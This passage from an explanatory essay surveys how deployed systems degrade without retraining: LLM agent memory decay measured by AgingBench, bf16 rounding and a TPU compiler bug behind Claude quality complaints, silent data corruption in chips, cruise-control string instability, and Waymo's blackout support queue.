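The loop requires alarms that change what happens to patients, and some recent evidence suggests they do. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two evaluations of sepsis alerts in use. One reported 18.7 per cent lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours, and the other reported a 17 per cent fall in mortality after a hospital introduced a deep-learning model. Neither was randomised. Staff may respond fastest when patients are obviously ill or shifts are well staffed, and the review rates the first study at serious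 risk of bias. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a randomised trial that reported a 35.6 per cent reduction in mortality with an early warning system, but those results are preliminary.

Effects of this size would not necessarily stop an alarm from sounding. If early treatment reduced the 40 per cent risk in the sepsis example by 17 per cent instead of 75, the recorded risk would be about 33 per cent, and the model would still raise the alarm after every retraining. The alarm would stop only for patients whose untreated risk was between 20 and about 24 per cent. The published results therefore support the first step of the loop, but they do not show a deployed model failing after retraining.

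Hospitals can limit the danger by estimating each patient's risk under a stated treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. This works best with data from randomised trials. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary records from after deployment are not enough to work out what patients' risk would have been without the model, unless further assumptions hold. For example, it helps if the hospital recorded treatments before and after it introduced the alarm, and if the alarm affected patients only through those treatments. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or not, though these are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends.

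### How an agent's memory can go wrong

An agent can change without any retraining, because it stores text between sessions and reads some of it back later. If *Mₜ* is its memory before session *t* and *Hₜ* is the conversation in that session, the new memory is:

*Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ)*

where *U* is the procedure that writes the memory and *θ* stands for its settings, including the language model it uses. The weights can stay fixed while *M* changes after every conversation. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, present AgingBench, a set of tests that measures how this affects an agent's answers. They distinguish four mechanisms.

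- **Compression** loses information when the agent summarises or rewrites its memory. The agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask, and each rewrite is another chance to drop a membership number or a name.
- **Interference** can occur even when the agent has lost nothing and no fact has changed. The user's library number is still in memory, but so are an uncle's and a cousin's, and the agent gives one of those.
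- **Revision** errors concern details that change, such as where the user works. Questions about the history itself, such as how many times the user has moved, are harder still.
- **Maintenance** errors follow work on the agent, such as replacing the language model that writes its memory.

AgingBench generates a long history for an imaginary user. A program plants facts, updates and similar details about other people in everyday conversations, and records the correct answers. Histories in the main experiments have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The user states all the lasting facts in the first eight sessions, and 12 competing values for each fact appear later. At ten checkpoints, the agent answers questions from its current memory. A strong model given the complete history answered 99 per cent correctly, so nearly all the questions can be answered from the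 history.

To find where an error arises, Zhu and colleagues repeat each question under altered conditions. They first let the agent work normally. Next, they give it the relevant items from its own memory, which removes any error in searching. Finally, they give it the relevant passages from the original conversations, which also removes any error in what it stored. If *A₁*, *A₂* and *A₃* are the shares of correct answers under these conditions:

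*search error = A₂ − A₁*

*storage error = A₃ − A₂*

*use error = 1 − A₃*

If the shares were 60, 75 and 95 per cent, search would account for 15 points of error, storage for 20 and use for 5. The supplied material includes the rival values, so the agent still has to choose between them. In one case, the user's budgeting app worked with one bank and another person's app worked with a different one. When asked about the user's bank, six of seven memory systems named the wrong one. Better search would have corrected three of them, while the other three had not stored the information they needed. Zhu and colleagues present these results as indications of which stage likely failed, not as exact measurements of cause.

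### Which agents got worse

The table gives the percentage of lasting facts that agents recalled correctly at session 8 and at session 50. The models are OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini and newer gpt-6-luna, and Anthropic's claude-haiku-5.5.

| What the agent reads | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna | claude-haiku-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete history | 93 → 8 | 100 → 94 | 97 → 97 |
| Passages found by searching the history | 95 → 58 | 99 → 62 | 98 → 69 |
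| A notebook the model edits | 48 → 19 | 90 → 87 | 97 → 92 |
| A short running summary plus the latest session | 52 → 7 | 49 → 2 | 91 → 8 |

The newer models nearly eliminated the decline when they read the complete history or kept a notebook. They made little difference to the search-based agent, because a separate index chooses the passages before the model sees them. The running summary failed with every model, but it could use only 2 per cent as many words as the text it replaced, and Zhu and colleagues wrote its instructions themselves. Memory systems from other developers dropped at most 24 per cent of the facts from storage.

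Those systems had more trouble with changes. MemoryOS gave a non-current version of 78 to 87 per cent of revised details, whichever model it used. SimpleMem did so for 43 per cent with gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent with gpt-6-luna. With the complete history, after 200 sessions and 30 versions of a detail, gpt-6-luna gave the current version 83 per cent of the time but the correct number of versions only 6 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep such information in a structured record and update it continually.

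Upgrading the model that maintains a system's memory can also do harm. The experiments replaced this model at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run. When claude-haiku-5.5 took over a running summary from claude-haiku-4.5, the share of stored facts still present at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the change. Replacing the model made almost no difference to memory systems that search a store of separate items. Results for memories that the model rewrites, such as the summary, varied widely between histories, so the individual figures are less reliable than the difference between designs.

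One agent kept a summary in which gpt-6-luna had noted the user's favourite skincare brand. As the summary grew, the note moved from 40 per cent of the way through the text to 93 per cent. The software enforced a word limit by cutting text from the end, which removed the note between sessions 30 and 35. This cutting rule was a latent fault from the first session, but the agent answered the question about the brand correctly for 30 sessions. In another run, gpt-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and later named a colleague's and a roommate's favourite brands as the user's.

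Many of these failures were silent, since a wrong name is hard to tell from a right one. However, the instructions asked for only a name or number, which discourages a model from saying it does not know. Zhu and colleagues also asked agents to use remembered facts in a task, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist. The agents were less accurate than with direct questions, and they asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of their unsuccessful replies.

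### From simulated sessions to real months

AgingBench's curves show how accuracy falls as similar material accumulates, but they cannot be converted into a rate of decline per month. Fifty sessions could represent seven weeks of daily use or almost a year of weekly use, and the benchmark packs the competing material of 200 sessions into those 50. The curves are good evidence that each mechanism can occur and that memory designs differ, because the paired runs hold everything else constant.

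Agents could do better or worse in real use than in the tests. A real user may repeat an important fact or correct a mistake, whereas many planted facts appear only once. But real users often ask for tasks that depend on a remembered detail without naming it, and the agents did worse on those. Zhu and colleagues say the next step is to compare their results with records from agents in production.

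Relatively little research on agents examines how their behaviour changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems published up to March 2026. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether behaviour stays valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general. Silent failures occur in production agent systems, but linking one to an ageing memory requires a copy of the memory from before the failure. An operator that kept dated copies could ask the agent the same question with each copy and find out when the answer changed.

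## How can chips, compilers and sensors make a sound model fail?

The same weights can give different answers on different equipment. Chips round numbers, and the compiler, which translates the network's code into instructions for a particular chip, affects how precisely the chip carries out each step. A camera's software determines what picture the network receives. If any of these has a fault or is replaced with a different make, a model that passed its tests can fail even though nobody has retrained it.

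### How rounding can change an answer

Computers store fractions with a limited number of binary digits (bits), so they round most numbers. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 23 bits after the leading digit. The 16-bit format bf16, which is common in language models, keeps only seven. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bf16 values are 1/64 apart, or about 0.016, so 2.001 and 2.003 both become 2.0, whereas they remain distinct in fp32.

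A model's scores for two possible next words can be so close that the second word wins in fp32 but the two tie in bf16. A program that breaks ties by taking the first candidate will then choose the first word in bf16. Two parts of one system that run at different precisions can therefore disagree about which word is best.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives about 1.008 after rounding. Starting with 1 gives exactly 1, because each small number is rounded away. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel, so the order can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size (the number of requests processed together).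 As *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, the other prompts in a batch can change the order of operations. The answer one person gets may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models always output the most probable token, so nothing was random by design. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

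| Model | AIME'24: bf16, fp32 | MATH500: bf16, fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15, 0 | 1.04, 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60, 0 | 1.59, 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71, 0 | 0.83, 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92, 0 | 0.94, 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points amounts to fewer than three of them. The first two models are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, and a small difference early on can change the rest of the text. In one example, "know" was more probable than "have" on one set-up, by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, but on another "have" was more probable, by 46.65 to 46.64.

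These differences make faults harder to reproduce, because an engineer who has kept the weights and the exact input may still get a different answer on another server. They don't make one set-up better than another. Average scores can hide the differences, as the title of *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) suggests. Two types of GPU could each get 80 questions out of 100 right and still disagree on as many as 40 of them. Companies still usually compare equipment by averages. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), for example, reports that Meta trained tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA chips and that the training loss differed by no more than 0.3 per cent. That is good evidence that training works on both, but it doesn't show that the resulting models give the same answer to a particular question.

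Computing in fp32 removes most of the variation but takes more memory. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the calculations in 32.

### How a repair exposed a compiler bug

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs, one with a history going back to the previous year.

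Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one at random from the most probable. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. Each model is too large for a single chip, so the software compares probabilities held on many chips to find the highest. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, and they added a workaround.

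The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processor works natively in fp32, and the XLA compiler could speed up the program by converting some operations to fp32. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable identified different ones. In a simplified example, one step computes the highest score in fp32 as 2.003 and sets it as the minimum for keeping a token. The next step has the same token's score in bf16, as 2.0, so it discards the best token. Anthropic concluded that the mismatch was expected behaviour of a compiler setting that is on by default.

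In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens that fixed the mismatch, and the engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. The software used approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. Because of the bug, it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

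The bug was hard to pin down because the operation's result changed depending on which other operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the code gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs).

The compiler bug was a latent fault that the workaround had masked for about eight months, until a repair to something else exposed it. Adams had warned that repairs can introduce new defects, but this defect already existed. A reviewer who read only the new code could have found it correct.

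Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and withdrew the change from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the change from Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the problem in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change from it as well. The company then switched to an exact version of the operation and moved more of the calculation to fp32, accepting a slight loss of efficiency.

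### Why the evaluations missed the damage

The compiler bug overlapped with two others.

| Bug | Start | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. | Sonnet 4 |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
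| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The choice of tokens was sometimes wrong. | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing error initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the routine change.

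Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to detect from an average score. Suppose misrouting affects 0.8 per cent of requests and reduces their chance of a correct answer from 80 to 50 per cent. The average score falls by 0.24 of a percentage point, while the standard error on a 500-question test is about 1.8 points. But if the system routes each message independently, a person who sends 50 messages has about a one-in-three chance that at least one will be misrouted.

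The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. An evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server would have missed the routing error, and Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

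Several bugs caused the complaints, and each had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. For example, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, compared with 16 per cent on Anthropic's own service. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bad answers harder to examine.

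Outside engineers disagreed about the lesson. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wonders whether using three kinds of chip is worth the loss in speed and customer experience. Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, criticises the apparent lack of unit tests (which check one small piece of code at a time) and Anthropic's decision to rely more heavily on evaluations. His criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic eventually isolated the faulty operation in a short program, and comparing its output with an exact calculation is a much more sensitive test than asking Claude general questions. But a unit test would have needed the right batch size and configuration to catch the bug, which could disappear when the surrounding operations changed.

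### Have later incidents followed the same pattern?

A few weeks later, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results in evaluations, so the team removed it. They also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug affected less than 0.25 per cent of sessions and could make the model switch language mid-sentence. Accuracy also fell each time the software summarised a long conversation to make room for more, much as it did for agents with a running summary in AgingBench.

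OpenAI's investigation may not have found every fault. Fitch, an independent developer who reported one in January 2026, says that a release of Codex from 1 October 2025 could silently give the programs it started different settings from the user's own. He says the fault appeared only in release builds and on certain computers, and that OpenAI's investigation missed it and nobody had reported it before him. The fault was in conventional software around the model.

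In 2026 Anthropic had another such incident, again with three overlapping changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

- On 4 March, the company reduced how much its models reasoned by default, to make them faster. It told users about this and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until 10 April.
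- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, each change affected different users at different times, and the evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning hid the second bug in most of the company's own command-line sessions. Users had been complaining for weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

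The failures overlapped and escaped notice in similar ways, but their causes differed. In 2026 the faults were in the product around the model, and Anthropic says its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. The first change was also a deliberate trade-off, so only the idle-session bug closely resembles the compiler bug: both were hidden defects that appeared only in a particular state. All these accounts except Fitch's come from the companies involved, which choose what to publish, so they cannot show how common such incidents are.

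### One model on five phones

Equipment can also change a network's answer before the network runs. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They then ran all the photographs through one image classifier, MobileNetV2, with fixed weights.

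Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59 and 64 per cent. Yet for 14 to 17 per cent of the images, the classifier was correct on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on another's. Even when one phone took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time. They converted the same raw images with two programs, as a stand-in for the image processing in different phones, and got contradictory results for 14 per cent of the images. Saving images in four common file formats gave contradictory results for nearly 10 per cent. When they loaded identical image files onto five other phones, the answers disagreed for only 0.64 per cent, apparently because two of the phones decoded JPEG files differently. The answers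 never disagreed with PNG files, which don't need JPEG decoding.

This result and the finding that the type of GPU matters can both be true, because the tasks are very different. The classifier makes one decision about each image, so a tiny rounding error matters only if two labels are almost tied. A reasoning model makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each affects the next.

For a phone app, the greater risk is probably the camera software. If an update changes how a phone sharpens or compresses its pictures, many of the app's individual answers could change even though its developer changed nothing. The app's overall accuracy could still stay about the same.

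Cidon and colleagues also trained the classifier to give similar answers to slightly altered versions of an image. They say this reduced the inconsistency by about 75 per cent. Their detailed results suggest that much of the improvement came from ordinary further training on phone photographs. That training alone left 7.2 per cent of images inconsistent on the two phones tested, compared with 3.9 per cent for the best version of the new method. The phones are now old, but more recent work on GPUs confirms that average scores can be similar even when individual answers differ.

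### When a chip miscalculates without an alarm

Chips can normally differ in how they round, but some calculate wrongly. In silent data corruption, a program finishes without an error message but its output is wrong. Error-correcting codes protect against accidental bit changes in memory, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that silent corruption gets past them. The codes can't correct a sum that was already wrong when it was stored.

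The usual cause is a defect in the silicon that produces errors only with particular data, voltages or temperatures. Nobody can test every combination. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years.

Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips of the kind cosmic rays cause. Meta gives no time period, so the figure is better read as the share of devices with a fault than as a rate of errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that at least ten times as many defective chips pass factory tests and reach data centres as the industry's published targets allow.

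Earlier figures give a better idea of how often silent data corruption occurs. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* cites a Meta training run in which engineers found six cases in 54 days across about 16,000 GPUs. That is one case every nine days for the whole cluster, or one in about 400 years of use for an average GPU. The per-GPU average can mislead, because a defective chip may miscalculate repeatedly while a sound one may never do so. The count also excludes any cases that nobody noticed.

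In training, a wrong number can affect the gradients, which determine how to adjust the weights. Sometimes the error produces a value such as "not a number", which spreads through later calculations and can halt the whole cluster. A wrong value that looks reasonable is worse, because the other machines use it and training appears to progress although the model is not improving. Meta says the effects can take weeks or months to observe. A defective chip could therefore leave a latent fault in the weights that remains after engineers replace the chip.

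*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million hours of computing time. Some faults produced infinity or "not a number", while others turned a result into zero or flipped some of its bits, usually more than one. A check for invalid values would catch only infinity and "not a number" at the point where the error arises. The simulation used small test programs, and in a real network a large wrong value could still become invalid later. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied actual defective chips in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which they describe as the first study of how such chips affect the training of language models.

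A defective chip running a deployed model can produce wrong answers for everyone whose requests it handles. Large errors are fairly easy to detect, but Meta says smaller ones can take hundreds of engineers to trace.

A case from conventional software shows how confusing these faults can be. In RocksDB (2026), an engineer on that database describes an unchanged test that had passed for four years and then failed twice in two months, both times on the same new type of CPU. An instruction that should supply random numbers was returning zero too often and reporting success, but only on some cores and when memory was busy. Because the fault affected a whole type of processor rather than a single worn chip, it could have caused many machines to fail in the same way.

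*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a search service behind ChatGPT. Engineers at OpenAI looked for one cause and eventually found two. One was a single machine whose processor miscalculated, though they could not reproduce the error in several weeks of stress tests. The other was an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. While handling certain errors, the library left an address unprotected for roughly a ten-billionth of a second, and a signal arriving in that time could overwrite it.

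Bronson estimated that the chance of this was about one in 100 million each time. But an overloaded machine could repeat the step 10,000 times a second, which would cause a crash about every three hours. The bug had probably been harmless in this service until engineers changed the signal-handling code in a way that made it use enough memory to reach the address. The team had ruled out the correct explanation for the library bug based on evidence from the faulty machine, when they still believed that all the crashes had one cause.

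### When the equipment itself gets old

Some chips are defective when they leave the factory, and others deteriorate in use. Meta reports that a device may fail its checks only after months of service. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* lists heat and heavy workloads among the conditions that make such faults more likely. A chip that passes a thorough test on its first day may therefore need testing again.

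The usual delay before these defects appear is harder to establish. *ITHICA* (2026), which tests a new way of finding defective processors, draws on more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service because they behaved suspiciously. It lists ages of 6 to 81 months for servers with confirmed defects. These ages don't measure how long the defects were dormant, because an 81-month-old server may have started to miscalculate only recently or may have done so unnoticed since it was new.

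Sensors can also age, which causes a form of data drift. If the plastic cover over a doorbell camera slowly turns cloudy, every picture loses contrast even though the street has not changed. Cidon and colleagues found that barely visible differences between images can change a classifier's answer, so gradual wear could plausibly do the same. They did not measure the effect of wear, and they left variations in cameras and lenses to future research.

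Analogue memory is unusual because age can change the weights themselves. Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell and use the cells to do the calculation. In one type, called phase-change memory, conductance tends to fall over time according to a power law:

*G(t) = G(t₀) · (t / t₀)^(−ν)*

where *G(t₀)* is the conductance at a reference time *t₀* after somebody programmed the cell, and *ν* describes how fast it drifts. With an illustrative *ν* of 0.05, a cell first measured after one minute would have lost about 48 per cent of its conductance after a year. If every cell drifted equally, the chip could multiply its results by a single correction factor. Cells differ, however, so the relative sizes of the weights also change, and the network gradually becomes a different one from the network its developers tested.

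## How can devices that each work properly fail together?

Devices that each work properly can fail together when the behaviour of one affects the others. In a line of cars, each car reacts to the one in front, so a small slowdown can grow as it travels back. Hundreds of driverless taxis can depend on one support centre that has enough staff on an ordinary day but not during a blackout. Programs that set prices can adapt to one another until customers pay more than they would if the programs competed. Testing a single car, taxi or program may not reveal these problems.

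### How a small slowdown grows along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car ahead. Suppose a car slows briefly by 5 mph, and the car behind it slows by 5.5 mph before it recovers. If every car enlarges the dip by the same factor of 1.1, the dip after *n* cars is:

*dₙ = d₀ × 1.1ⁿ*

The dip grows to 2.6 times its original size, or 13 mph, after ten cars, and to 6.7 times, or about 34 mph, after twenty. The second driver would hardly notice the extra half a mile per hour, but the twenty-first would brake hard with no apparent cause on the road.

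Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if some of them grow. A string-unstable line can produce a phantom traffic jam, one with no apparent cause, whether people or automated systems are driving.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. In most of the tests, one car with cruise control followed a lead car that drove at set speeds, slowed down and sped up again. The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the researchers fitted an equation to its behaviour:

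*acceleration = k₁ (s − η − Tv) + k₂ (u − v)*

Here *s* is the gap to the car ahead, *v* is the car's own speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The target gap is *η* when stationary, plus the distance the car travels in *T* seconds when moving. The numbers *k₁* and *k₂* determine how strongly the system reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The fitted model also included a delay of up to a second in measuring *s* and *u*.

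All seven systems were string unstable, at both their shortest and their longest following distances. If one ignores the delay, the equation damps every disturbance only when:

*k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2*

With the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted, the left-hand side is between 0.30 and 0.90 for the 14 combinations of car and setting, so a small adjustment would not cure the instability. According to the formula, a longer time gap or a stronger response to differences in speed would help. However, a longer gap means fewer cars on the road, and drivers may dislike it because others cut in.

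The researchers then put seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph, all set to the shortest following distance. The lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each following car braked harder than the one ahead of it, and the last dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and returned control to the driver. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted equation predicted that the last car would slow only to a little under 34 mph, so the equations may understate how unstable the real systems are.

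String instability showed up with only one automated device present, unlike the standoff between the two hospital delivery robots. Gunter and colleagues had to measure whether the car slowed more than the one in front, which a driver or safety inspector would not normally check. Testers who know what to measure can therefore find some interaction failures in a single device, which is easier than testing every mixture of models that might share a lane.

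Whether a test reveals string instability also depends on how the tester disturbs the car. An earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that the cruise control of a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable too, but that a moderately long line of such cars could still damp some disturbances. This is possible because the effect depends on how long the disturbance lasts. For the car in the seven-car test, the equation implies that a line enlarges waves in which speed takes more than about 20 seconds to fall and recover, and damps quicker ones. A string-unstable car could therefore pass a test that used only short dabs of the brake.

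These findings do not prove that cruise control makes traffic worse, because Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers. They caution that commercial systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do. But the problem continued after the 2018 models' first years on the road. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how lines of vehicles move, still cites the amplification of speed disturbances by some production systems as a motivation.

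### Do neural networks damp the wave?

The cruise controls in these tests were conventional controllers. A neural network trained to follow the car ahead could be better or worse, depending on what its developers reward during training.

*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) compares two versions of such a network. The version trained without a stability requirement was string unstable at every steady speed. For the other version, the developers added a training loss term that penalised the growth of disturbances. With enough weight on that term, the network was string stable at every steady speed. As they increased the weight, the network's simulation error first fell and then rose.

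Because of underspecification, a network that predicts one car's next move well may still enlarge each dip in speed by a few per cent. This error barely affects an accuracy score computed one car at a time, but it compounds when twenty cars in a line run the same network, because each car enlarges the dip of the car ahead.

Other learned controllers have damped disturbances without such a term. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. In simulation, five cars with this controller followed a leader whose speed varied at random, and the last car had the smoothest ride. The result was similar when the leader copied the movements of a real car recorded in Naples. These results are encouraging but don't establish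 string stability, because the unstable 2015 electric car could also damp some disturbances.

Interaction can even be the purpose of the design. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues trained controllers to smooth stop-and-go waves on a Tennessee highway. In simulations based on real journeys with many such waves, equipping 4 per cent of the cars saved more than 15 per cent of the fuel. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), Jang and others ran controllers of this general kind on 100 cars on the same highway in November 2022, in the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

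A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any number of simulated journeys. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ₂ Stability Guarantees* (2026) offers one for a conventional controller with a neural network that adds corrections. The car's motion and the network's corrections affect each other, so a disturbance can travel round the loop between them repeatedly. Suppose the car enlarges a signal by at most a factor *γ₁* and the network by at most *γ₂*. If *γ₁ × γ₂* is less than 1, the disturbance shrinks on every trip round the loop. With factors of 1.5 and 0.6, for example, it shrinks to at most 0.9 of its size each time. A second theorem extends the guarantee from one car to the whole line, under further conditions on the controller and on the size of outside disturbances. This theorem assumes that all the cars use the same control law, so it doesn't cover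 a line that includes another manufacturer's car.

### When every car needs help at once

Devices that never react to one another directly can still fail together if they use the same service. Each device relies on a quick response, which it gets as long as the others are not sending requests at the same time.

In an invented example, a company's driverless taxis send an average of 20 requests a minute to a support centre whose staff can answer 40 a minute, so waits are short. Then a citywide disruption raises the rate to 60 requests a minute. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. At 40 answers a minute, a taxi that asks for help at that point will wait 15 minutes. When the disruption ends and the rate falls back to 20 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute, so it takes another half-hour to clear.

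The delay depends on how far demand exceeds capacity, so it can appear suddenly as a fleet grows. At 39 requests a minute, this centre would have short queues when several requests arrived together. At 45, the queue would grow by 300 requests every hour for as long as the demand lasted, even though the cars themselves had not changed.

Something like this happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. The Cyprus Mail reports that Waymo's cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, and that the company halted its service until the next day.

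Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. The blackout caused a sudden rise in these requests, which backed up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The post does not give the number of requests or the length of the waits.

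Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. The latent fault was a procedure designed for a small fleet that stayed in place as the fleet grew to more than 2,500 cars in several cities. Waymo said at a later city hearing that about 70 people at a time were available to help its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. One person for roughly every 36 cars is plenty if cars rarely need help and need it at different times.

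CBS News also reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. That is less than 1 per cent of the 7,000 successful crossings, and a single car with such a record in a blackout might look quite dependable, but these stops happened in the same city on the same evening. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

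### Was the queue the whole explanation?

Waymo's account is probably right, but other things may have contributed. CBS News reports that the 5G mobile network failed and that the cars lost contact with their base, which Waymo does not mention in its post. This is a different fault from a queue of requests, because extra staff would shorten the queue but could not help a car that was unable to send its request. Both faults could have occurred, in different parts of the city.

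In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests several possible causes but labels them as speculation. The cars might have been cut off from remote staff or rejected their advice, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Smith has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and points out that such systems can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage.

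He also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. The invented queue therefore understates the problem, because its number of new requests does not depend on how many cars are already waiting. If every ten waiting cars block one more, which then needs help too, demand rises as the queue grows. Staff who answer the oldest request first may also tell a car to move while another robotaxi is still blocking it. Smith suggests that this kind of jam is hard to clear when each vehicle is treated as independent.

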